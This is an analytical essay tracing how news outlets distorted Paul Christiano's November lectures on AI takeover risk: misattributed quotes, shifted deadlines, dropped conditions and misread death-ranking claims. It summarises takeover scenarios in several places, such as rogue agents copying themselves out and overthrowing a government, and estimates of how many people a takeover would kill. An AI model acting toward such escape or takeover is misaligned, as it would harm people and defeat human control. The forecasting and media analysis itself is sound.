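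Judging by its content alone, the French article looks as if it was based on Gizmodo's. Its summary gives Christiano's two posts at OpenAI, the risk within six to 12 months and the coin flip, and Dellinger gives the same facts in the same order. The summary also says the coin flip applies if laboratories carry on at full speed "sans aucun contrôle externe" (without any outside control). Christiano's condition, as Wilkins quotes it, was about building AI as quickly and easily as possible. Dellinger added "without intervention" in his own words, just before the quotation.

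The Telegraph played a similar role for the reports that led with Hinton. Sanganee named the paper for Danish readers and linked to it, but Daily The Patriot gave no source. Its item starts, like B.T.'s, with Hinton's warning to EU leaders in Dublin, but it includes the six-to-12-month risk, which B.T. left out. It also mentions AI destabilising governments, which resembles Newsweek's second article, so the writer probably combined at least two reports. The byline is "DailyPakistan", the name of another Pakistani news outlet, which may have combined them first.

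The writer at Daily The Patriot was fairly clearly using older material. The item was published on the evening of Saturday 14 November and said that Hinton "will present his concerns" in Dublin, but according to Sanganee, the meeting had taken place on Friday. The item also spells Christiano's name "Cristiano", which could easily happen in retyping or translation but not in copying and pasting.

EconoTimes is the hardest to trace because its article credits no other outlet and has no direct quotations from Christiano to compare. The writer could have listened to both the podcast and the lectures, or could have taken one figure from The Next Web and the other from almost any article in the first wave. EconoTimes published two other stories about OpenAI under the same byline that day, 46 minutes apart, so the writer may not have had time to listen to a 99-minute podcast and three evenings of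 lectures.

### Wrong days and other slips

Gibbs's first article and the line under Wells's headline both put Monday's lecture on Tuesday. Wells almost certainly didn't copy the mistake from Newsweek, even though he was writing a day later, because he quotes far more of the lecture than Gibbs does and gives the correct day in his text. There were three lectures that week, and two people probably made the same mistake independently.

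The slip does cause some confusion at Newsweek. Gibbs's second article correctly reports that Christiano spoke on Tuesday about AI recruiting human allies. It links the words "lecture was one of three" to her first article, which describes a different lecture and also places it on Tuesday. The photo caption in the second article is dated 11 October, exactly a month before the third lecture. The first article also has a stray comma before a full stop in the middle of a quotation. These errors don't change what Christiano said, but they suggest the articles were produced in a hurry.

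Field called the lectures "inaugural" three times, once in the text and twice in captions, although it was the third year of the series. Wilkins called them an "AI ethics summit". Sanganee's article has Hinton meeting "the European Council for AI", probably a garbled version of the line under the headline, which has an informal European Council summit about AI. The Telegraph's link has him warning "ministers" instead. (Scott and Wells put the lectures at the Metro Toronto Convention Centre, which is correct, as the John W. H. Bassett Theatre is inside it.)

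EconoTimes reported that the lectures ran from 9 to 13 November, but they ended on the 11th. The writer may have assumed that a series starting on a Monday would run through Friday, and could have checked the dates against the foundation's schedule or the three recordings. EconoTimes also illustrated the article with an AI-generated picture of people listening to a lecture in Toronto, even though video of the real lectures was on YouTube.

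## Who said "dead or enslaved"?

Buck Shlegeris wrote "dead or enslaved" in a post on X. He runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be misaligned, and he did not speak at the Hinton Lectures. Dellinger quoted the post in Gizmodo on 12 November and attributed it to Shlegeris. Four days later, Wilkins quoted most of the post in Futurism as something Christiano had told his audience in Toronto.

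Shlegeris saw "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year misalignment would stop "you", the reader, from living normally. You might be "dead or enslaved", or there might be collateral damage, for which he gave two examples in brackets: the release of bioweapons and the start of major wars. (The sentence begins with "Overall", so he had probably written more before it.)

Every post on X has an ID number that encodes when it was published. Shlegeris's post went up at about 4:43 pm Toronto time on Tuesday 10 November, nearly a day after Christiano's first lecture began and a little over an hour before his second. Wilkins linked to a recording that Mowshowitz lists as day one. Christiano can't have been reading out the post in that lecture, because Shlegeris hadn't published it yet.

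Shlegeris was probably giving his own view, not repeating something Christiano said on Monday. He wrote in the first person, Dellinger treated the view as Shlegeris's, and none of the five journalists who worked directly from the lectures quotes Christiano saying anything like it.

### How Gizmodo credited it

Dellinger began with Christiano, covering the AI accident, the coin flip and the September percentages. He then said Christiano was not alone and quoted two other people, Eli Lifland and Shlegeris. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had posted about two hours before Shlegeris. After looking at new research on AI speeding up its own development, he was "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. Dellinger then gave Shlegeris's name, job and employer, linked to the post, and quoted the sentence, including its examples.

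The article attributed the statements correctly and clearly. Dellinger was slightly less careful about how the forecasts were related. He wrote that Shlegeris "went further", although Shlegeris was talking about a different event from Lifland or Christiano. According to the line under Gizmodo's headline, other researchers agreed with Christiano that AI could kill everyone soon, which overstates both posts.

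### What Futurism printed

Wilkins quoted Christiano on the AI accident and the coin flip. He started the next paragraph with Shlegeris's sentence, followed it with "Christiano continued", and ended with a sentence that Christiano did say, about the risk remaining exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

In Gizmodo, that last sentence directly follows the coin flip, so "the risk" means the risk of an AI takeover. In Futurism, it directly follows the 20%, so "the risk" seems to mean the chance of being dead, enslaved or caught up in collateral damage. Readers could easily conclude that Christiano expected a 20% chance of this even if governments responded sensibly. He gave no number for that case, and Shlegeris's sentence contains nothing about policy.

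The arrangement also makes the mistake hard to notice. Someone who checked the coin flip and the remark about policy against the recording would find both, and might reasonably trust the sentence between them. It even fits the argument. After a coin flip that applies only if developers race ahead, a careful forecaster might well go on to give an overall figure, and here is a sentence that begins with "Overall" and contains one. None of the journalists who covered the lectures reports Christiano giving an overall percentage in Toronto, so the borrowed sentence fills a real gap. (The two numbers don't quite belong together, since the coin flip covers three years and the 20% covers one. But Wilkins left out the three years.)

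Futurism also made smaller changes to the sentence. It replaced the brackets around the 20% with dashes and "%" with "percent", which is ordinary house style. It also cut the examples of bioweapons and wars without marking the cut with an ellipsis. That matters more, because "collateral damage related to all this" is very vague without the examples.

The headline kept "dead or enslaved" in quotation marks, attributed the words to an OpenAI board member, and left out the 20% and the collateral damage. A screenshot of Christiano lecturing appears directly below it. The article never names Shlegeris.

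Much of the headline's force comes from the speaker's job. People expect the head of an AI safety nonprofit to worry about AI, but the same words from an OpenAI board member sound like an admission. Wilkins then criticised Christiano for making such comments while on the board, so part of his criticism is based on a comment Christiano didn't make.

Wilkins linked to Gizmodo's article, which names Shlegeris, in the paragraph just before the misattributed sentence. It is not known how the two men's words were mixed up.

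### The Ukrainian version

At 11:01 Kyiv time the next morning, the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал ("Channel 24") published *Член ради директорів OpenAI оцінив ризик загибелі людей через ШІ за рік* (2026), which credits Futurism as its source. Its title for search results and browser tabs translates as "OpenAI board member estimated the risk of people dying because of AI within a year". Neither Christiano nor Shlegeris had given such an estimate.

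The headline on the page itself is closer to Futurism's, and has the board member saying that in just a year we could end up enslaved or dead. The subheading is "Slaves of artificial intelligence". The writer told readers that Christiano had put the risk more specifically, then paraphrased Shlegeris's sentence, including the 20% and all three outcomes. The part about people dying, ending up in slavery or becoming collateral victims is in bold. Because the sentence was paraphrased and translated, a suspicious reader couldn't find Shlegeris just by searching for the exact words.

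The Ukrainian text is clearer than Futurism's about misalignment. It explains the term as a mismatch between an AI system's goals and human values, whereas Wilkins used it without explanation.

The worst distortion is in the short description that 24 Канал wrote for search engines. It says Christiano spoke of a 20% probability that people will die or end up in slavery because of AI failures. Futurism's headline left out both the collateral damage and the 20%. 24 Канал's description includes the 20% but applies it only to death and slavery, with no time limit. Search engines often show such descriptions under a link, so some people may have seen only that sentence.

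24 Канал also links to a Russian version whose web address contains the same title, about a board member estimating the risk of people dying within a year.

| Version | Speaker given | Number | Time horizon | What was cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's post, quoted by Dellinger on 12 November | Shlegeris | "maybe 20%" | Within a year | Possibly some earlier sentences |
| Wilkins, article, 16 November | Christiano | "maybe 20 percent" | Within a year | Shlegeris's name, and the examples of bioweapons and wars |
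| Wilkins, headline | An OpenAI board member | None | One year | Also the 20% and the collateral damage |
| 24 Канал, article, 17 November | Christiano | About 20% | Within a year | Same as Futurism's article |
| 24 Канал, headline | An OpenAI board member | None | Within a year | Same as Futurism's headline |
| 24 Канал, search description | Christiano | 20% | None | Shlegeris's name, the collateral damage and the time limit |

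### What the 20% covered

The 20% figure was Shlegeris's, and he gave it for a whole list of outcomes joined by "or", not just for being dead or enslaved. Such a list is at least as probable as any of its parts, so his post implies that the chance of being dead or enslaved is at most about 20%. The chance is lower if he thought a reader might stay alive and free while a war or an epidemic made normal life impossible.

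He didn't break the figure down, so the numbers here are invented to show how much room it leaves:

- Dead or enslaved within a year: 8%
- Alive and free, but unable to live normally because of war, disease or other damage: 12%
- Total: 8% + 12% = 20%

Someone with these beliefs could have written the same post, and so could someone who split the total into 2 and 18, or 18 and 2.

The Covid-19 pandemic shows how much the two parts can differ. In 2020 it kept a large share of the world's population from living normally, and the great majority of them survived. Someone who predicted in 2019 that a virus would soon disrupt your life, by killing you or shutting down your city, would have been right about billions of people, but a headline that mentioned only the killing would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

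The post also leaves open how bad the disruption has to be and how long it must last. Bioweapons and major wars are fairly severe, but they are only examples. A cyberattack that cut off a reader's electricity for several weeks might also count, if misaligned AI was behind it.

### Why it misstates Christiano's view

In the Patel interview, Christiano put the probability that AI systems take control from humanity within one year nearer 10% than 1%. The figure in Futurism was Shlegeris's probability that misaligned AI wrecks a reader's daily life, so it is not a doubling of Christiano's estimate.

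Either event could happen without the other. AI systems could take over and leave many people's routines mostly unchanged, at least for the first few months. Or a misaligned system could release a pathogen or start a war, and people could then shut it down. There would have been no takeover, but many people would be unable to live normally.

Mowshowitz complained about this kind of confusion that same week, in an article on how people were revising their forecasts. "Different people are talking about different things," he wrote. He distinguished, among other things, the time until AI has some impact on the physical world, the point of no return, a visible AI takeover and the death of everyone. In his own forecast for 2027, he listed losing control of the future and having life "seriously disrupted" as separate possibilities, both realistic but unlikely.

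A person can therefore hold both estimates at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a takeover within a year is 10%, and that 8 of those 10 percentage points are cases where a reader's life is seriously disrupted before the year ends. If disasters short of a takeover add another 12 points, the chance of serious disruption is 20%. Christiano might agree with Shlegeris's figure, though there is no report of anyone asking him.

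Futurism gave its readers a probability for "dead or enslaved", an outcome Christiano had not put a number on, and that is probably a bigger problem than the number itself. None of the other reports of what he said in Toronto mention enslavement, and his definition of a takeover would cover a world in which AI systems simply ignored people.

The borrowed sentence also made Christiano's warning sound more imminent. The one-year deadline in Futurism's headline came from Shlegeris, whereas Christiano thought much of the risk was further off.

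When the podcast came out on 16 November, people could hear Christiano give his real figure, but they could also read a Futurism article that attributed "maybe 20 percent" within a year to him. Anyone who believed both might have thought he had halved his estimate in a week, when he had probably raised it since September.

### Did anyone correct it?

On 17 November, a day after publication, Futurism's article had no correction notice, and its modification date was still the 16th. Futurism may have corrected it since. A new headline wouldn't remove the phrase completely, because the article's web address also associates an OpenAI board member with the words "dead" and "enslaved", and anyone who shared the article has also shared that address.

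24 Канал's article had no correction notice either. At the bottom of the page, the outlet asks readers who spot a mistake to select the text and press Ctrl+Enter. But a Ukrainian reader would have had to go through Futurism to Gizmodo, both in English, to find the mistake.

No reply from Shlegeris or Christiano has turned up, but this is weak evidence that they stayed silent, because nobody has searched thoroughly and a short post on X would be easy to miss. Later in November, Anderson Cooper read Christiano's warning back to him on CNN, and Christiano had really said the words that Hopkins reports Cooper reading.

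A few searches in English found no other outlet that repeated the misattribution. Constantin and EconoTimes both wrote about Christiano's odds after Futurism did, and both used his own one-year figure. Constantin published on 17 November, about five hours after 24 Канал's article appeared, and EconoTimes published the next day. Both could have drawn on the podcast. Nobody has searched for other copies in Ukrainian or Russian, the languages in which 24 Канал's readers were most likely to pass the story on.

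## How did the reported odds and deadlines differ from his?

Wilkins also changed a forecast that Christiano did make. The Futurism article opens by describing a coin toss as perhaps "the best odds we get" for averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano gave those odds over a three-year period, and only for a race in which developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can.

A forecast like Christiano's has an event, a probability, a deadline and often a condition. Journalists changed each of these in at least some reports, mostly while shortening the forecast. A change is wrong if it contradicts what Christiano said, misleading if every word is defensible but most readers would get the wrong idea, and fair compression if readers lose some detail but still get roughly the right idea.

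### The coin flip within a year

Wilkins's deadline of "the next year or so" is wrong. Christiano opened the lecture with a three-year deadline, which appears nowhere in Wilkins's article. Dellinger's Gizmodo article, which Wilkins cited, put "within the next three years" straight after the coin-flip quotation. The quoted words don't include a deadline, so somebody who took them from the video could have missed it. Dellinger's sentence also starts with the risk in the next six to 12 months, and a hurried reader might have applied that period to the coin flip.

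The mistake is large by Christiano's own figures. His September estimates put only about a quarter of the three-year risk in the first year. He also gave superintelligence, the technology he mainly expects to cause a takeover, a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year if developers didn't slow down. A 50% chance of a takeover in that time would make the takeover more likely than the arrival of superintelligence.

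"Best odds" is also wrong, because the coin flip was the most pessimistic estimate Christiano gave and applied to the most reckless path he described. The phrase implies that the risk is at least 50% whatever governments and companies do. Wilkins quoted the condition in full two paragraphs later, so a careful reader could see that the opening didn't match it.

Wilkins also wrote that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months", and the article's summary line has "mere months". The headline's "One Year" came from Shlegeris. Every deadline in the article is about a year or less, but Christiano's remark about the accident had no deadline.

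### "Could be months away"

Editors can give an article a second headline for search results, browser tabs and links on social media. Gizmodo's second headline reads "OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away", but the one at the top of the article is about the AI accident and gives no deadline.

There is a good case for that title. Christiano said there was meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months, and he told the audience to react immediately. A week later he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. If forecasters gave a hurricane a 10% chance of hitting a city by Friday, "hurricane could hit by Friday" would be a normal headline, and residents would want to read it. "Could" means only that something is possible, and anyone who clicked on the Gizmodo link found the three-year deadline in the article.

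A headline that mentioned only the next six to 12 months would leave out much of the risk Christiano described. In Field's transcription he said "even in the next six to 12 months", and the "even" marks that period as the early end of what he was worried about. He then added that much of the risk was further out. Wells quoted that remark, but Dellinger, Field and Wilkins left it out.

Gizmodo's title is therefore mildly misleading. "OpenAI Board Member Warns of AI Takeover Within Three Years" would have been closer to the forecast at the same length of ten words. Nobody used that title, perhaps because it is less exciting.

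The description Gizmodo supplied with that title is worse, because it wrongly says Christiano was "joining other researchers predicting an imminent catastrophe". He and the two other researchers in Dellinger's article were describing a risk. Even Shlegeris, who put the odds at about 20%, thought it more likely that none of the outcomes on his list would happen.

The French article on Developpez.com, which was probably based on Gizmodo's, went further. According to its headline, the board member fears that a takeover is now only months away. "Fears" keeps some doubt, but the headline presents the early end of his forecast as the date.

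Other outlets handled the two periods better. Forbes Australia put "three-year alarm bell" in the headline, and Field displayed the six-to-12-month remark as a large quotation further down, so readers saw both. Wells asked whether this would take three years and answered "Maybe. Maybe less." His answer left out the possibility that a takeover comes later or never, but he then quoted Christiano at enough length to correct the omission.

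### What happened to the condition

The coin flip is the easiest number to follow through the coverage, because so many people repeated it.

| Version | Probability | Deadline | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, as quoted by Wilkins | "something like a coin flip" | Three years, from the context | Building AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can" | |
| Wells | "something like a coin flip" | Three years | Development "continues as rapidly as possible" | Fair |
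| Dellinger | "something like a coin flip" | Three years | Labs build as quickly as they can "without intervention" | Fair |
| Wilkins, opening sentence | A coin toss, as "the best odds" | "the next year or so" | None | Wrong |
| EconoTimes | "near 50%" | Three years | Labs "fail to take proactive steps" | Misleading |
| Mowshowitz | 50% | None | "If we press ahead as fast as we can" | Misleading on its own |

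Most of these versions mention building AI fast, but none of the paraphrases mention doing it the easy way. The omission matters a little, because Christiano's coin-flip odds were about people who take the easy way, and a company could build AI very fast and still spend heavily on safeguards. Wells's "continues" also suggests that developers are already building as fast as they can, whereas Christiano said that companies like OpenAI will not do so. Neither change alters his meaning much.

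EconoTimes changed the condition more. Its wording, "fail to take proactive steps", leaves out speed and replaces racing with neglect. Developers already take some safety measures. If a reader counts those as proactive steps, the 50% seems not to apply to the real world. If not, it seems to be the risk on the present course, which Christiano didn't say either.

Christiano also said the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, but a reader of the new wording could conclude that the danger mostly goes away once laboratories take some steps. The writer may have borrowed the condition from the podcast, where Christiano spoke of developers going full speed without precautions that would significantly slow them down, but he was giving a different number for a different period.

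Still, EconoTimes deserves some credit for keeping the two periods separate and for putting a condition in the headline, which Futurism did not do. Even readers who misunderstood the condition would know there was one.

Mowshowitz stated the condition accurately but gave no deadline. His previous sentence is about the next six to 12 months, so a reader new to the subject could easily apply the 50% to that period. He also wrote that things would "end disastrously", which is broader than a takeover. He reported the podcast figures better, summarising them as a risk of more than 10% in the next year if developers don't significantly slow down and printing Christiano's words directly underneath. If anything, his summary understates the full-speed risk, which Christiano had put at "significantly more" than 10%.

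Dellinger also jokingly gave odds of his own, writing that because companies wouldn't go at full speed, the risk of "total annihilation" would stay nearer a dice roll than a coin flip. The chance of rolling any given number on a die is about 17%, close to the 15% over three years that Christiano gave in September and that Dellinger had just quoted. But Christiano's 15% was for an irreversible loss of control, and he has not given a figure for annihilation.

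### From "can" to "will"

Patel called the podcast episode "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". The title is about what AI systems will be able to do, not what they will do. Armies in many countries also have the ability to overthrow the government, and in most years they don't use it. The title summarizes Christiano fairly and even slightly cautiously, since he had talked about being "three months or six months or 12 months away" and Patel chose the longest.

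Patel's written introduction is easier to misread. It gives a one-in-three chance of "superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year". Christiano meant that the superintelligence might exist within a year, but "within a year" could equally apply to "overthrow". A hurried reader might think he gave a one-in-three chance that AI overthrows the government by November 2027, which is more than three times the takeover risk he gave in the same conversation. None of the articles found so far printed that misreading.

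The Swedish statistician Häggström (2026) came closest to Christiano's warning. *Timelines are getting crazy short* describes rogue AI agents gaining control of the company that made them, copying themselves out, taking over internet infrastructure and overthrowing the US government. Häggström wrote that all of this "may plausibly happen" within six to 12 months unless people act very quickly to stop it.

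Häggström's version is fair, even though it goes from "can" in the podcast's title to "will". Christiano had confirmed on the podcast that he meant an actual takeover in that period, and Häggström also reported that Christiano considered the timing highly uncertain. But readers can't tell from "plausibly" that the risk was nearer one in ten than one in two.

Newsweek misled readers in the opposite direction from Futurism, by making Christiano seem less worried than he is. Gibbs told its readers that AI "may try to take over in the next three years". By Christiano's definition, a takeover has happened only when nobody can stop the AI systems, so an attempt that people defeated wouldn't count. An attempt is therefore less serious than a takeover and at least as likely, and "may" is weaker than "high risk".

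EconoTimes also understated the event. It described Christiano's takeover scenario as people losing the ability to stop a powerful AI system after a failure, and left out that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth. Software can be hard to stop without being in charge, as some of the computer worms that spread across the internet in the 2000s were.

### Three numbers in a week

Readers could see odds of 10%, 33% and 50% within days of one another, and all three could come from accurate reports. Wells and Dellinger reported 50% on 12 November, and Patel reported 33% on the 16th. Constantin put 10% in a headline on the 17th, and EconoTimes reported both 10% and 50% on the 18th.

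The 50% that Gizmodo reported on the Thursday was Christiano's conditional estimate for three years, while the 10% in Constantin's headline the following Tuesday was his overall estimate for the same event within one year. Someone who saw both might reasonably think that he had become far more optimistic, although his overall estimate had probably risen since September.

Would it be enough to tell readers about the different periods? It would help, but a reader who knew the periods and missed the condition would still get a strange result:

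- A steady 10% a year adds up to about 27% over three years, because 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.
- To reach 50% over three years after a first year at 10%, the risk in each of the next two years would have to be about 25%.

The 50% assumes an all-out race and the 10% doesn't, so comparing them can't show how much Christiano expects the danger to grow after the first year, though he may well expect it to grow. This reader would conclude that he expects it to more than double.

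The 10% and 33% figures both cover one year, but they refer to different events. The 33% is the chance that superintelligence exists, if developers don't slow down. Wilkins's version of the coin flip is the most confusing, because it gives five times the probability in Constantin's headline a day later for roughly the same event and period. By moving the deadline, Wilkins removed one of the two clues that would have let readers make sense of both articles, and the opening sentence left out the other.

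Constantin gave a careful version in little space. The headline has the 10% and the year, and the line below it adds that Christiano had warned a week earlier in Toronto of a high risk within three years. In about the first hundred words of the article, she quotes his loose wording ("more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk"), reports the higher risk if developers race ahead, and gives the one-in-three odds for superintelligence "unless the industry slows".

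"Next year" in the headline could mean 2027, while Christiano was talking about the 12 months after the interview, but the two periods overlap for more than ten months. "Without precautions" also leaves out that he meant precautions that would significantly slow developers down. Any short article will lose details like these. EconoTimes, by comparison, reported that he "assigned a 10% chance", which sounds like a more exact estimate than he gave.

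The body of Dellinger's article deserves similar credit because it gives the coin flip, the three years and a condition in one sentence, with the September estimates right after. People who saw only the search result read "months away".

### How much of this was Christiano's doing?

In the published accounts of the Toronto lectures, the only odds Christiano gave for a takeover were even, and they applied to a scenario he didn't expect. Journalists who wanted to tell readers how high a "high risk" was had no other number from the lectures to use. He had published an overall estimate for the same three years in his September statement, and if he had repeated or updated it on stage, reporters could have printed both numbers. Dellinger included the September estimate anyway.

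His adjectives are also unclear. He called the overall risk "high" but the risk with realistic policy responses "exceptionally high", which, taken literally, makes the safer world sound more dangerous. He presumably meant that the risk would still be far above what people normally accept, and this probably seemed clear in the theatre. But he never defined "high" in numbers, and people disagree widely about what such words mean.

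Christiano also gave different near-term periods on different evenings, so Scott correctly reported an upper limit of 18 months and Field correctly reported one of 12. In a little over a week, he talked about four different events: a takeover, a fatal accident, superintelligence and AI that could overthrow a government. On the podcast, he went from the 10% for one of these to the one in three for another with almost no pause.

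In his defence, Christiano was careful in several places where the reports were not. He defined a takeover as soon as he used the word. He put the coin flip's condition in the same sentence as the number, so journalists could leave it out only by cutting the sentence. He also came back to the three years to explain that the risk was spread unevenly across them. Conditional estimates are useful because they show how much depends on what developers and governments do, which a single overall figure would hide.

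Writing things down doesn't guarantee much either, since Semafor cut both conditions from his September sentence about deaths.

Christiano could probably have kept the coin flip from becoming the number most people associated with his lectures, which would also have prevented the impression that he had changed his mind a few days later. It is harder to blame him for the deadline of "the next year or so", because he had put the three years in what he called his most important sentence and repeated them the following night.

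## Does "the most likely reason they will die" mean that AI will probably kill most people?

No. Christiano told his Toronto audience on the first night that, for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. He was ranking causes of death, and the top cause can still account for a minority of deaths. Cancer, for example, is the leading cause of death in Canada, but nearly three in four Canadians die of something else.

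The sentence is easy to misread because it contains the word "most" twice. "Most people in this room" refers to how many listeners the ranking applies to, and "most likely" refers to AI's place among their possible causes of death. Someone summarising from memory could easily merge the two and conclude that AI will probably kill most people.

The word "accident" can also mislead. Christiano meant deaths caused by AI systems escaping human control, not by people misusing AI. The word was in Newsweek's headline, but Gibbs didn't explain it in the article, so some readers may have pictured a driverless car crash.

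### How likely does death by AI have to be?

For any one person in the audience, A is the chance that AI will eventually kill them. If AI doesn't kill them, they will die of something else, and the simplest assumption is that the other causes keep their usual shares of deaths. The share of the leading ordinary cause is s.

- Chance of dying because of AI: A
- Chance of dying of the leading ordinary cause: s × (1 − A)
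- AI is ahead when A > s × (1 − A), which rearranges to A > s ÷ (1 + s)

Statistics Canada's *Deaths, 2024* (2026) attributes 26.2% of that year's 326,779 deaths to cancer. The Canadian threshold is therefore 0.262 ÷ 1.262, or about 20.8%. In the United States heart disease comes first. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, count 694,708 deaths from it among 3,094,593 in 2025. That is 22.4%, which puts the American threshold at about 18.3%. (Both sets of figures are preliminary, but later corrections would hardly move the thresholds.)

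A chance of roughly 20% is enough to make AI the most likely cause of death, whereas "probably" implies a chance above 50%. If 1,000 Canadians each had a 25% chance of dying because of AI, then on average AI would kill 250 of them, cancer about 197 and heart disease about 133. AI would be the most likely cause of death for each of them, but about 750 would die of something else.

The average is a bit artificial, because a takeover would affect everyone at once. A 25% chance that AI kills all 1,000 people and a 75% chance that it kills none would give the same average. In that case, the most likely number of deaths from AI in the group is zero, even though AI is still the most likely cause of death for each person.

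The threshold also depends on how statisticians group diseases. Cancer is many diseases, and if Statistics Canada ranked each type separately, heart disease would lead with 17.7% of deaths and the threshold would fall to 15%. The shares of ordinary causes could also change. Advanced AI that stayed under control might cure some cancers, which would lower the threshold further.

### Older and younger listeners

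Age matters mainly because older people are more likely to die of something else before any takeover happens. At the 2025 death rates in Ahmad and colleagues, only about 1% of Americans aged 25 to 34 would die over ten years, compared with roughly three quarters of those aged 85 and over. A takeover ten years from now could therefore kill at most about a quarter of the older group. This makes Christiano's claim much easier to defend for young people than for very old people. Nobody seems to have published the ages of the people in the theatre.

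The leading cause of death also accounts for a different share of deaths at different ages. In Canada in 2009, cancer caused 47% of deaths between ages 55 and 64, according to Statistics Canada's *Ten leading causes of death by selected age groups, by sex, Canada*. Its figures work out to 38% for ages 45 to 54, and accidents were the leading cause for ages 25 to 34.

Putting 47% into the formula would raise the threshold to 32%. But that is the wrong share for a 60-year-old in the audience, who will most likely live past 64. The share for all ages is a better guide to how someone will eventually die, because most people die old. (About 77% of the Americans who died in 2025 were 65 or over.)

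### Do Christiano's own estimates reach the threshold?

A takeover, as Christiano defines it, doesn't have to kill anyone. A person's chance of dying because of one is the probability of a takeover multiplied by the share of people it would kill on average. In Toronto he didn't estimate that share, and said only that many deaths were "reasonably likely".

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Shlegeris's nonprofit, Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive. He puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25%, and expects around 35% of people to die if humanity survives. Together, these estimates give an expected death toll of about 51% (25% + 75% × 35%).

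Greenblatt argues that sparing people would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, so even a slight wish to keep people alive might be enough. But killing large numbers of people could help AI systems seize or keep power. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort". He also counts some things as death that a statistics office wouldn't, such as rewiring people's brains without their consent.

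Greenblatt had put the chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85%, but one commenter put it at 10–15% at most. If the commenter is right, the share of people killed would probably be much higher than half.

The table shows how likely a takeover must be, over a person's lifetime, for AI to become their likeliest cause of death.

| Average share of people a takeover would kill | Probability needed, Canada | Probability needed, US |
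|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 21% | 18% |
| Three quarters | 28% | 24% |
| Half | 42% | 37% |
| A quarter | 83% | 73% |

Christiano's September estimate of 15% over three years is below the threshold in every row, even the one where everybody dies. A three-year figure of 20%, the minimum that his November remarks seem to imply, would reach it only in the United States, and only if a takeover killed more than nine in ten people. The coin-flip estimate reaches the threshold if half of people die, since 50% × 50% is 25%. But that estimate assumes an all-out race, and Christiano did not attach that condition to his sentence about the accident.

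These estimates cover only three years, but the sentence had no deadline, and most people in the theatre could presumably expect to live for decades. His September figures imply a risk of just under 6% a year in the second and third years. If the risk stayed at that level, the total would reach about 37% after eight years and 44% after ten, enough for the sentence to be true in both countries if a takeover killed half of all people.

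AI accidents short of a takeover would add to this risk. Greenblatt points out that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Christiano has probably become more worried since September. Somebody with his views could therefore mean the sentence literally.

But this defence relies on years for which he gave no figure that autumn. The yearly risk might well fall. If researchers solved alignment, or governments slowed development for long enough, the total could level off well below 37%. His listeners had also just heard him talk about the next three years, and many must have applied that period to the accident too. So the sentence is compatible with his estimates but doesn't follow from them, and anyone who thinks a takeover would kill a quarter of people or fewer should probably reject it.

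Christiano could have defended the claim more easily if he had limited it to deaths in the next three years. His 15%, multiplied by one half, gives a 7.5% chance that AI kills a given person in that time, assuming the deaths come quickly. At 2025 rates, an American aged 45 to 54 has about a 1.1% chance of dying of anything else within three years, and one aged 65 to 74 about a 5% chance. For most people under 75, AI would be more likely to kill them over those three years than all other causes combined, though they would still have a better than 85% chance of surviving.

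### What reporters made of the sentence

Dellinger began his Gizmodo article by listing the top three causes of death in the United States: heart disease, cancer and unintentional injuries. He wrote that, according to Christiano, AI "could soon become a deadlier threat than any of them". Christiano's sentence doesn't include the word "soon", but his estimates for the next few years support it, and "could" presents the threat as a possibility.

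Gizmodo's headline is also close to the original. It has Christiano telling the audience that an AI accident is the most likely thing to kill "them", which loses only the "most" in "most people". (Dellinger wondered briefly whether people working in AI might be more exposed than everyone else, then observed that AI isn't a toxic gas.)

Newsweek applied the claim to the reader instead of the people in the room, calling an AI accident the "most likely reason you will die". Dropping the reference to the room changes little, because a takeover would be unlikely to affect only a theatre in Toronto, and the threshold is slightly lower for Newsweek's American readers than for Canadians. Dropping "most" matters more, because the claim is clearly false for a reader who is 95 or has terminal cancer. "You will die" also sounds like a threat.

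The headline is still a fair summary for most readers, and Gibbs opened the article with the full quotation. Newsweek's description for search engines, by contrast, understates Christiano's claim. It says an AI accident "could be" the most likely cause of death for "many people", and both phrases are weaker than his.

Hopkins's newsletter about the CNN interview turns a ranking into a certainty. The line under its headline, that AI is "the most likely thing to kill you", is much like Newsweek's. But Hopkins then compares Christiano to a character in a mystery who calmly announces "that there is going to be a death", and names the victim as "us". Hopkins himself reports that the sentence Anderson Cooper read out mentioned both the lecture hall and "most of the people".

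Wilkins's claim in Futurism that AI accidents would top the list within months doesn't follow from Christiano's sentence. He was ranking the ways people now alive may eventually die, and that ranking is already either right or wrong. AI could overtake cancer and heart disease in the death statistics within months only if a catastrophe happened in that time, and Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%. Futurism makes a milder claim in its summary line, that AI "could become one of the leading causes of death".

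The line under the headline of Wells's newsletter, "AI will probably kill most of us, a top AI researcher said", is the furthest from the original. For that to be true, the chance that AI kills more than half of humanity would have to be above 50%. None of the odds Christiano gave in Toronto are that high. Even if developers raced ahead and every takeover killed most people, the chance would be 50%, because a takeover itself would be a coin flip.

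A few paragraphs below his summary, Wells quotes Christiano saying that a takeover would end human self-determination "even if we don't die", which is evidence against the summary. But the line about AI killing most of us is also the newsletter's description for search engines and shared links, where people could read it without the quotation.

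## Why did some reports credit the warning to Geoffrey Hinton?

Some reports probably credited Hinton because he was passing the warning on. He found Christiano's forecast frightening, said so publicly, and was about to brief EU leaders on AI. Two news items, in the Danish tabloid B.T. and on the Pakistani site Daily The Patriot, then attributed Christiano's three-year timeline to Hinton. B.T. ran a headline that, translated, has a Nobel-winning professor warning that "AI will kill us in three years", without even the "probably" that Wells used.

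Hinton issued his own warnings that month, and some outlets reported them correctly. But none of his reported statements from November includes a three-year deadline.

### What Hinton said at the lectures

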